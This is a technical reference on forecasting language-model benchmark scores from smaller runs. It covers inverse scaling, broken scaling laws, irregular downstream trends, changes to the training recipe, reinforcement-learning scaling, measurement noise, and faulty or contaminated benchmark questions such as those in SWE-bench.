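A benchmark's overall score can stay flat while the scores on its parts move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo found this on MMLU, where accuracy stays near chance until about 3 × 10²² FLOP. They sorted the questions into ten groups by how well models below that amount of compute did on them. On the easiest questions, performance rose with compute, then fell, then rose again from about the point where overall accuracy takes off. On the hardest questions, it fell and later recovered. Below 3 × 10²² FLOP, the two trends roughly cancelled out in the average.

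One of the hardest questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the threshold gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". The wrong answer looks much like the distractor in NeQA.

Wu and Lo found that scores on easy and hard questions followed opposite trends on six tasks where overall scores jump suddenly, but not on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores improve steadily. Sorting the questions by the models' own scores could have produced part of this pattern. As small models become more confident without becoming more accurate, their scores drift up by chance on some questions and down on others. The sorting puts the first kind in the easy group and the second in the hard group, so the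 two groups' scores diverge even if the questions are equally difficult.

They also built a forecasting method, *Slice-and-Sandwich*, on this pattern. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and leaves out the middle one. It fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the scores on the easy questions and a parabola to those on the hard questions. It then extends both curves, averages them and converts the result into accuracy.

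Slice-and-Sandwich used models below the threshold to forecast the rise on MMLU, which an ordinary sigmoid missed. On an arithmetic task, the sigmoid's forecast was decent, but only Slice-and-Sandwich captured the acceleration. On an analogies test, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large, while the sigmoid forecast a flat line. Wu and Lo plot these comparisons but give no error figures, so it is hard to say how accurate the method is.

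The forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curves. A parabola fitted to scores that are falling more and more slowly must eventually turn upwards, whether or not the real scores do. Fitting fourth- or sixth-degree polynomials to the hard questions gave poor forecasts. The MMLU forecast also failed with the usual fifth-degree curve when the fit stopped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3 × 10²². Wu and Lo also chose each threshold by looking at where accuracy rose, which nobody can do before the larger models exist.

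### Broken scaling laws

A more general approach is to use a formula that can bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together. Each join is called a *break*. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and d is the value of x where the break occurs. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. Well above d, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). If c₁ has the opposite sign to c₀ and is larger in absolute value, the curve changes direction. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

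Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on 20 language-model datasets. They fitted each formula to results from smaller amounts of training data and used it to predict the results for larger amounts. The broken law was the most accurate on 15 of the 20 datasets, including seven of the ten that contained results on BIG-Bench tasks.

This success depends on having data from around the break. If c₁ = 1 and f = 0.5, the bracket lowers the curve by only 0.005% at a hundredth of the break's position, by 29% at the break, and by 90% at ten times the break's position. If c₁ were −1, the bracket would raise the curve by 0.005% at the first of these points. No benchmark can measure a difference that small, so both curves would fit the proxy runs equally well even though one eventually falls far below the other.

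Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. The break came at around 415 training examples. Even though they averaged over 1,000 runs at each amount of data, they could extrapolate accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

### How common irregular trends are

The contest deliberately sought unusual tasks, so its results don't show how often scores on ordinary benchmarks fail to improve predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against pretraining loss for the 46 tasks from which Gadre's team had selected 17 for its average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

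They also found that the choice of validation data, the text used to measure loss, can change which training data looks better. When they measured loss on web text from C4, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama reached good scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, at a higher loss than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed, probably because RedPajama contains much more code than C4. Switching the validation data changed the models' measured losses but not their CoQA scores.

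Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results on ten of the tasks with those of Magnusson's team, which had trained models on some of the same data. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Gadre's version of the test listed fewer answer choices, but the models' architecture and other details also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of choices.

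The 39% figure depends on the models tested, so it is not the share of all benchmarks that can be forecast. The models were small, with at most 1 billion parameters in Magnusson's case, and a task can appear to have no trend because the models are too similar. BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson's results but showed one in Gadre's, which covered a wider range of losses.

Random error can hide a trend too. On a test with 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score 3 or 4 points too high or too low. If true accuracy rises by only 2 points from one model size to the next, the measured score may well fall.

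Lourie and colleagues also used a strict standard, counting a task as predictable only if its scores were close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put tasks with a sudden, S-shaped rise in a separate category because such curves are hard to extrapolate. But several of the methods described earlier fit that shape, sometimes with errors of only a few points. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and leave open whether better measurement will make more tasks predictable.

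These replies weaken the figure more than they weaken the advice that comes with it. Even if fitting a sigmoid or testing larger models revealed a regular trend in half of the 28 irregular tasks, a forecaster who picked one of the 46 tasks at random would still have about a 30% chance of getting an irregular one.

### Inverse scaling in recent models

Newer models have largely overcome some of the tasks that won the contest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the winning tasks, and most of these models got nearly perfect scores on Hindsight Neglect. The experiment varied the length of the models' reasoning rather than their size. Longer reasoning helped or made little difference on most of the old tasks, but it lowered scores on new tasks designed for the study. A forecast that extrapolates to a larger reasoning budget can therefore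 miss a drop in scores, as can one that extrapolates to a larger model.

Recent evidence of inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks concerns individual problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, including GSM8K and BoolQ. Small models did better than large ones on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 points. Large models did better on 715.

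Hakim attributes the failures to large models giving overly long answers that introduce errors. When large models were told to be brief, their accuracy on these problems rose by 26 points, and the small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15 in the seven models retested. On the GSM8K problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

The retest probably exaggerates the effect of brevity. Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them, and some of those failures would have happened by chance. Almost any new prompt would change which mistakes the models made and so reduce the gap. A fairer test would compare the short-answer prompt with another new prompt of the usual length. On BoolQ, short answers didn't reduce the gap.

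Models that process images as well as text show a similar pattern. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that smaller open-weight models beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons, often on tasks that require spatial reasoning across several images. When the researchers retested 375 such cases with step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96, and the lead reversed in 101. They did not test proprietary models, whose sizes are unknown.

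### Checks before trusting a fit

A forecaster should plot each task separately before fitting or averaging scores. The plots should include checkpoints from within each run as well as the finished models. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) describes scores on some tasks falling during a single pretraining run while scores on most others rise. The checkpoints are particularly important to a developer who forecasts the rest of a run from its first part. If a score falls, reading a sample of the questions will often show whether the answer key is wrong or the questions contain a distractor.

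When a task's average score stays flat, the forecaster should split the questions by difficulty. Sorting them with one set of small models and plotting the scores of another set, trained with different seeds, avoids the sorting problem in Wu and Lo's analysis. If scores on the easy and hard questions still move in opposite directions, real changes are cancelling out in the average, and a forecast that it will stay flat is unsafe.

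Holding out the largest proxy run tests whether a curve fitted to the smaller runs extrapolates at least one step. If the curve misses that run by much more than the measurement error, the forecaster shouldn't extend it to the target. But a curve that passes this test can still miss the target badly. In the opening example, a line through the three smallest runs predicts the fourth run's 35% exactly but misses the target by 63 points.

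In that example, the proxy runs' score of 35% is a warning, because a score that far below chance on a large test means the model has learned something that leads it to wrong answers. The forecaster can then try the same questions on other developers' larger published models. If those score well above chance, the fall probably reverses somewhere between the two sizes, although a different training recipe could also explain the improvement.

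## When the final run differs from the small ones

A scaling law predicts what the same recipe would achieve at a larger scale. But by the time the target run starts, developers may have found better data, changed the architecture or added a stage of training. Proxy runs with the old recipe don't measure the effect of these changes.

If the final run uses a better recipe than the small runs, the forecast will be too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the old recipe needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same score. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so the target model should beat the forecast by 0.48 × 8, or about 4 points. That is as large as the average error in Bhagia's forecasts, which kept the recipe fixed.

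This calculation works only if the change helps every task as much as extra compute would. New data can raise the score on one task and lower it on another, so the forecaster also has to work out which step of the forecast a change invalidates.

### A new architecture

A different architecture usually changes how quickly loss falls with compute, so the forecaster has to refit the first step of a two-step forecast. The second step, from loss to task score, may still hold. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints from *transformers* (Llama and GPT models), which compare each token directly with earlier ones, and from Mamba models, which instead carry forward a running summary of the text.

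They related a model's loss on general text to its task loss with this formula:

task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the general text and the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. Models trained on the same data fell close to one curve even if they differed in architecture, size, context length or optimiser settings. Changing the tokeniser usually moved the curve slightly, while changing the training data moved it a lot.

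The table shows some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of many sources.

| Training data | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss | ARC Easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
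| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the C4 models do better on HellaSwag and the Pile models do better on MMLU. A single curve that predicts task performance from loss therefore can't be right for both datasets.

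Architecture mattered less than training data, but it still affected some benchmarks. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have the same loss on that text, yet their ARC Easy losses differ by 0.46, which is over 40% of the gap between Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu and Mamba trained on C4. A forecaster who changes the architecture should therefore check its effect on the benchmark of interest. The experiments measured only task loss, so they don't show whether accuracy would agree equally well.

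In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on this correspondence between loss and ability to compare architectures by loss alone. They expect research on data to need different techniques.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

The correspondence can fail even when the data stays the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from random grammars and from an existing language model, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to that minimum.

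On text from one grammar, two models with the same architecture and 235 million parameters reached losses of 3.204 and 3.206. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal representations scored 89.9% on one task with the first model and 83.1% with the second, which had an extra training objective meant to damage its task performance. Even without such an objective, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, depending on the text, and scores kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

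Liu and colleagues attribute this to *flatness*, meaning that small changes to a model's parameters barely affect its loss. They argue that ordinary training gradually moves models towards flatter solutions, and they found that the flatter models did better on tasks.

These results are compatible with Mayilvahanan's because the differences were most prominent near the minimum loss, which Liu and colleagues say currently takes too much compute to reach on real text. The correspondence is therefore a reasonable assumption for ordinary changes of architecture, but a riskier one for a new training objective or an unusual optimiser, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only conventional ones.

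### A new data mixture

If the final run uses different training data from the small runs, both steps of the forecast become unreliable. Losses on two different training mixtures aren't comparable, and even when loss is measured on the same test text, the relationship between loss and task scores changes with the training data. Developers therefore often train a small model on each candidate dataset and pick the dataset whose model performs best.

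*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small runs pick the right dataset. It covered models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on each of 25 datasets with three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, the right choice was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models scored higher on average across ten benchmarks and the three seeds.

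Ranking the datasets by their 150-million-parameter models got about 80% of the 300 pairs right, leaving about 60 wrong. The smaller runs used roughly a fiftieth of the compute. Some of the mistakes probably mattered little, because the measure counts a near-tie the same as a large gap, and scores from repeated runs at 1 billion parameters could have a standard deviation of 2 points.

Predictability varied greatly by benchmark. ARC Easy rankings were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, while HellaSwag needed far more and BoolQ was barely predictable without the target runs. For HumanEval and another coding test, ranking small models by accuracy was little better than guessing, but ranking them by the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correct decisions to about 80%. This change did not help on two mathematics tests.

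Ranking datasets by their results at one size fails when the order changes at a larger size. Suppose one dataset gives 40% at the small size and gains 4 points per tenfold increase in compute, while another gives 38% and gains 6. They tie after a tenfold increase, and the second leads from then on. Magnusson and colleagues report that the fitted trends cross frequently, but that rankings are accurate enough to imply relatively few real crossovers. Noise could produce many of the crossovers in the fitted trends.

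In principle, fitting a scaling law to each dataset could predict when one will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none led to better choices between datasets than ranking them at a single model size with the same compute. When fitted to every size below the target, the better versions missed the target's accuracy by 2.6 to 3.2 points on average, even though the target used only 2.3 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. Errors of that size matter when two datasets differ by a point or two. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points, because every run had the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

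*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used its proxy metrics to rank these same 25 datasets, so its evidence also covers only models up to 1 billion parameters.

### Longer training, repeated text and a final stage

A forecast based on compute alone is less accurate when the final model is trained past its compute-optimal length. In the example from the start of this reference, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.065 nats. At the same compute but 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 2.039. A curve fitted only to runs at 20 tokens per parameter would be too optimistic by 0.026 nats. Gadre's formula can correct for this because it includes the number of tokens per parameter.

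Repeated text is harder to handle because the formula treats every token as new. Suppose the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model has only 500 billion distinct tokens and goes through them four times. If repeated text were as useful as new text, the loss would still be 2.065. If the model learned nothing from the repeats, the loss would be 2.109. The true value should lie in between, unless repetition makes the model worse. The 220-million-parameter proxy run uses 64 billion tokens and doesn't need to repeat any, so it can't show where in that range the target will fall. The developer could get some evidence by giving each proxy run a sample small enough that it also makes four passes, although larger models may respond to repetition differently.

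Many developers finish pretraining with a stage of selected data, such as mathematics, code and worked answers. This changes the data mixture just before the model is evaluated, so a conversion curve fitted to models trained without the stage may no longer apply. Methods that forecast a run from its first part, such as NeuNeu, have the same problem because the early checkpoints precede the new data. The proxy runs need to include this stage too, with the same share of training tokens as in the final run.

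### Training on the test task

Selected data may improve benchmark scores partly because it resembles the benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, because the training data need not contain any test questions. It may contain instructions and answers in a similar format, or the developer may have chosen it because it raised benchmark scores in earlier experiments.

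They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when reports on new models began to mention such practices. Their formula was

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pretraining compute, c is the point where scores start to rise, r is chance accuracy, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A curve fitted to the older models would have underestimated the newer ones' scores by about that much.

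The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Fine-tuning only older models also reproduced the gap, raising their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 points on GSM8K compared with the same models without fine-tuning.

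Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the format rather than memorised answers. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no clear lead over older models when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers, but they had a large lead on the same questions when the prompt listed the options, as in MMLU.

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could also make up for weaker mathematics in pretraining, so the models may have differed in ability as well as in familiarity with the test. The size of the shift matters more to the forecast than its cause. On the invented curve that gains 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 7-point lead equals the gain from about 7.5 times as much compute.

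### Reinforcement learning

Total compute does not capture how reinforcement learning changes scores, so this stage needs its own curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Adding 3.75% to the compute on the invented curve would raise the forecast by about 0.1 points, but reinforcement learning can improve mathematics scores far more than that.

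During training, the model attempts each problem several times and a checker rewards the correct answers. The program makes the approaches behind better-than-average attempts more likely. Khatri and colleagues model the resulting pass rate, R, as a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

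The ceiling is hard to estimate early. Both invented curves below start from a pass rate of 20%:

| Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Curve with a 60% ceiling | Curve with a 70% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (measured) | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| 4,000 (measured) | 37.8% | 37.4% |
| 8,000 (measured) | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| 16,000 (forecast) | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 58.1% | 64.7% |

Noise could easily hide the difference at 4,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts are still close after one doubling of compute, but they differ by more than 6 points at 100,000 GPU-hours.

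Khatri and colleagues mostly tested short extrapolations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. For many experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours, they fitted it to the first 8,000. The full runs were 2 to about 2.8 times as long as the fitted portions, and the curves were already levelling off, which made the remaining change smaller and easier to predict.

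The pass rate was measured on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. The model's scores on AIME, a separate mathematics competition, also improved steadily, but the fitted curve's accuracy was measured on the held-out problems.

Small changes to the recipe can change the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, because it reduced small differences between the probabilities computed by the program that generates answers and the one that updates the model. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or order the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that led at low compute fell behind later. Others became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted only to data from before that point does not predict a collapse.

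Each curve holds for one starting model and one set of training problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. It also reports that training on mathematics and code together still gives a sigmoid for each subject. These results suggest that the shape is general, but a forecaster who has not trained the base model still has to guess its starting pass rate, its ceiling and its speed of improvement.

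### Whether pretraining results predict the final score

A base model's scores seem to be an incomplete guide to its scores after reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one improved while the other got worse. The Gemma model had already received instruction tuning and the Qwen model had not, so the difference may come from earlier post-training as well as from pretraining.

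The direction of change can also depend on how many attempts the test allows. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, the success rate on one attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after training, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

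Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their theory, reinforcement learning makes the model favour strategies that work on the training problems, while preserving the base model's preferences among them. Performance on a new task improves if its solutions use the favoured strategies and falls if they need others. Consistent with part of this theory, the average number of distinct strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 per question across 240 questions.

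About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. A forecaster who wants to know which strategies reinforcement learning could amplify would need many attempts per problem from the base model.

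Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to the early part of training and used them to predict later scores. The accuracy of these predictions varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

Ordinary loss is a poor substitute for this information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* found that loss poorly predicted the ranking of its 18 reasoning models, though those models came from six families and six post-training recipes. Loss should predict better for a single developer who keeps data and post-training fixed, but none of these studies took small models through both stages and used them to forecast a larger model's final score.

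### Repairing the forecast

The least compute-intensive way to correct the forecast is to rerun the smallest proxy models with the new recipe and calculate how much compute the old recipe would need to match each one. With the model sizes from *DataDecide*, rerunning the 60-, 90- and 150-million-parameter models takes about 3% of the compute of one run at 1 billion parameters. If the new recipe needs its own hyperparameter tuning and doesn't get it, the comparison will understate the recipe's benefit.

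The forecaster needs to compare the old and new recipes at several sizes because the benefit may change with scale. Suppose the old recipe needs 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2 times as much compute to match the new one at three sizes, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. If the decline continues, the old recipe will need only 1.4 times as much at a target with 100 times the compute of the largest test. On the invented curve, the new recipe would then add about 1 point to the score instead of 4. If the data has changed, the forecaster should also refit the conversion from loss to score using checkpoints from the new runs.

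This approach works less well for reinforcement learning on hard tasks. If every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Small models may therefore gain nothing from a stage that helps the target model a lot. The developer can instead run the stage on an earlier large model, then fit a new curve once the target's reinforcement learning is under way.

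A developer who forecasts each stage separately can replace estimates with measurements as training proceeds. Before the run, the developer forecasts the base model's loss, the effect of the final pretraining stage and the gain from post-training. After pretraining, only the gain from post-training is still uncertain. If the errors of the three forecasts are independent, with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 4 points, the error in the forecast of the final score has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points before the run and 4 points after pretraining.

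If there is no time for new proxy runs, the developer can still adjust the forecast and widen its interval. Suppose the original forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the new recipe is probably worth between 1.5 and 6 times the compute. On the invented curve, that adds between 1.4 and 6.2 points. The developer should raise the forecast by about 4 points. If the range covers one standard deviation on either side, the total standard deviation rises to about 3.8 points. This assumes that the new recipe acts like extra compute. If it adds data that resembles the benchmark, the interval may need to be much wider, as the 19-point shift on GSM8K shows.

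## Measuring noise and testing the forecast on past models

A forecast can miss because the curve is wrong or because the benchmark scores contain random error. A forecaster can calculate much of the random error from the test results, but has to backtest the curve on past models to find out how wrong it tends to be.

### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its developers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For N questions and an accuracy of p, the typical size of this random error is the *standard error*:

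standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

| Questions | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 7.7 points |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 67% | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 50% | 0.4 points |

About 95% of measured scores fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy. GPT-4's HumanEval score of 67.0% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 74%, and a forecast of 62% could have matched the true accuracy exactly. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

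*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits this error into *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its true accuracy is 60%, and the standard error is 4.9 points with one attempt per question and 3.2 with ten. More attempts cannot bring it below 3.0, because these 100 questions may be easier or harder than usual.

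A forecaster who treated the ten attempts at each of the 100 questions as 1,000 separate questions would calculate a standard error of only 1.5 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for calculating standard errors, cites a result that the correct standard error can be more than three times as large as one that ignores repeated attempts.

Data noise matters when the HumanEval score is used as a measure of coding ability, but not when the goal is only to predict the score on the benchmark's own 164 problems.

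Comparisons between models are more precise if both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Wang calculates that if two models each solve about half of HumanEval, the difference between them has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when the analysis treats their answers as unrelated. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A developer choosing between recipes should therefore keep the result for every question, not just the totals.

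### Checkpoints, seeds and prompts

The standard error treats the model as fixed, but stopping training slightly earlier would have produced a slightly different model. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. For Bhagia and colleagues' largest proxy model, the standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints was 0.1 points on MMLU, about 1 point on OpenBookQA and 1.9 points on BoolQ.

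Repeating the whole run with a new seed shows more of the variation than comparing checkpoints from one run, but takes far more compute. Heineman and colleagues trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks whose scores differed most across these runs also varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Comparing checkpoints can therefore identify the noisiest benchmarks without training more models, though the correlation alone doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large.

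The standard error and the variation between checkpoints measure different kinds of noise, so neither can replace the other. As Wang points out, every checkpoint answers the same questions, so variation between checkpoints doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. One benchmark with about 33,000 machine-written questions has a standard error below 0.3 points, yet its scores varied more between checkpoints than those of the other benchmarks in one of Heineman's comparisons.

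The prompt adds further variation and is one reason for the 10-point differences between published scores mentioned earlier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3.0 and 4.5.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by using the same prompt and settings for the proxy runs and the target. If the forecast should also hold for other prompts, the forecaster has to test the proxy runs with several prompts and include the spread in scores in the error bar.

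### Signal and noise

Whether a given amount of noise matters depends on how far apart the models are. Heineman and colleagues therefore calculate two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last checkpoints / average score

The first formula uses scores from a group of models trained with similar compute, and the second uses scores from a single training run. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is signal divided by noise. Among models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio was 39.8 for HellaSwag and 4.8 for OpenBookQA. The models' scores were almost as spread out on OpenBookQA as on HellaSwag, but the noise was about six times as large.

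The ratio also changes with scale. At 32 billion parameters, it had fallen from 8.7 to 2.0 on Social IQa, where models were approaching the same score, and risen from 2.3 to 10.2 on a set of mathematics problems that small models rarely solve. A forecaster should therefore check the ratio at the size of the model being forecast, using other developers' models if necessary.

A high signal-to-noise ratio helps most with choosing between recipes. Using the small models from *DataDecide*, Heineman and colleagues found that, across benchmarks, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct choices between datasets. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that share well.

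For forecasting a score, they looked at noise alone. They predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks and found a correlation of 0.65 between the forecast error and the noise in the model's last checkpoints. Some correlation is inevitable, because even a perfect curve can't predict whether the final checkpoint will be slightly above or below its neighbours, so an error smaller than that noise is partly luck.

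Bhagia and colleagues report a stronger correlation, 0.82, between the variation in a small model's task loss and the error in predicted accuracy. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to and one of their ten tasks. Without Winogrande, the correlation calculated from their published figures is about 0.33. The 0.82 is also for accuracy predicted from the target model's true loss. For the complete forecast from model size to accuracy, the correlation is only about 0.32, even with all ten tasks. Noise is a useful warning sign, but forecasts can still be very inaccurate on a benchmark with little noise.

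Averaging the last few checkpoints of each small model is an easy way to reduce noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this before fitting their curves, the error in predicting the loss on correct answers (rather than accuracy) fell on 20 of 30 tasks. On GSM8K it fell from 7.5% to 3.9% of the true value, but on HumanEval it rose from 7.7% to 8.9%. Averaging the checkpoints of both the small and the large models also raised the share of correct dataset choices, judged by the average over all 30 tasks, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

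Another option is to keep only the parts of a benchmark with the highest ratios. With 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects, the share of correct dataset choices was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the full test. The researchers tried subsets of every size, so the gain may be smaller on new models. They suggest that low ratios may reveal poor questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would overlap by chance. Forecasting the score on 16 subjects also doesn't give a forecast of the full MMLU score, which is the one people quote.

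### Faulty questions

Adding questions to a test reduces random error but not the error caused by faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

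They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions over details that weren't in the description. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that names the function anything else fails.

If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a curve with a ceiling of 100% would overestimate strong models' scores. But contamination raises scores, so part of any improvement may come from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix or details of the description for some problems.

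OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

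A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it passed at least 56 broken ones even if it passed all 531 rated sound in the first review. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes, so faulty tasks can raise a score as well as lower it.

If an audit of the questions exists, the forecaster can score the proxy runs and past models on only the questions it found sound. Without an audit, the forecaster can fit the curve with several plausible ceilings and include the differences between the resulting forecasts in the error bar.

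### Running a backtest

A backtest should put the forecaster in the same position as before a real target run. Before looking at the larger models' scores, the forecaster writes down the whole method: the metric, the prompt, the formula, the rule for discarding runs and how to calculate the interval. They then fit the curve only to models below a certain size, or released before a certain date, and predict the rest. Apollo Research's backtest of six methods for agentic tasks appears in the next section.

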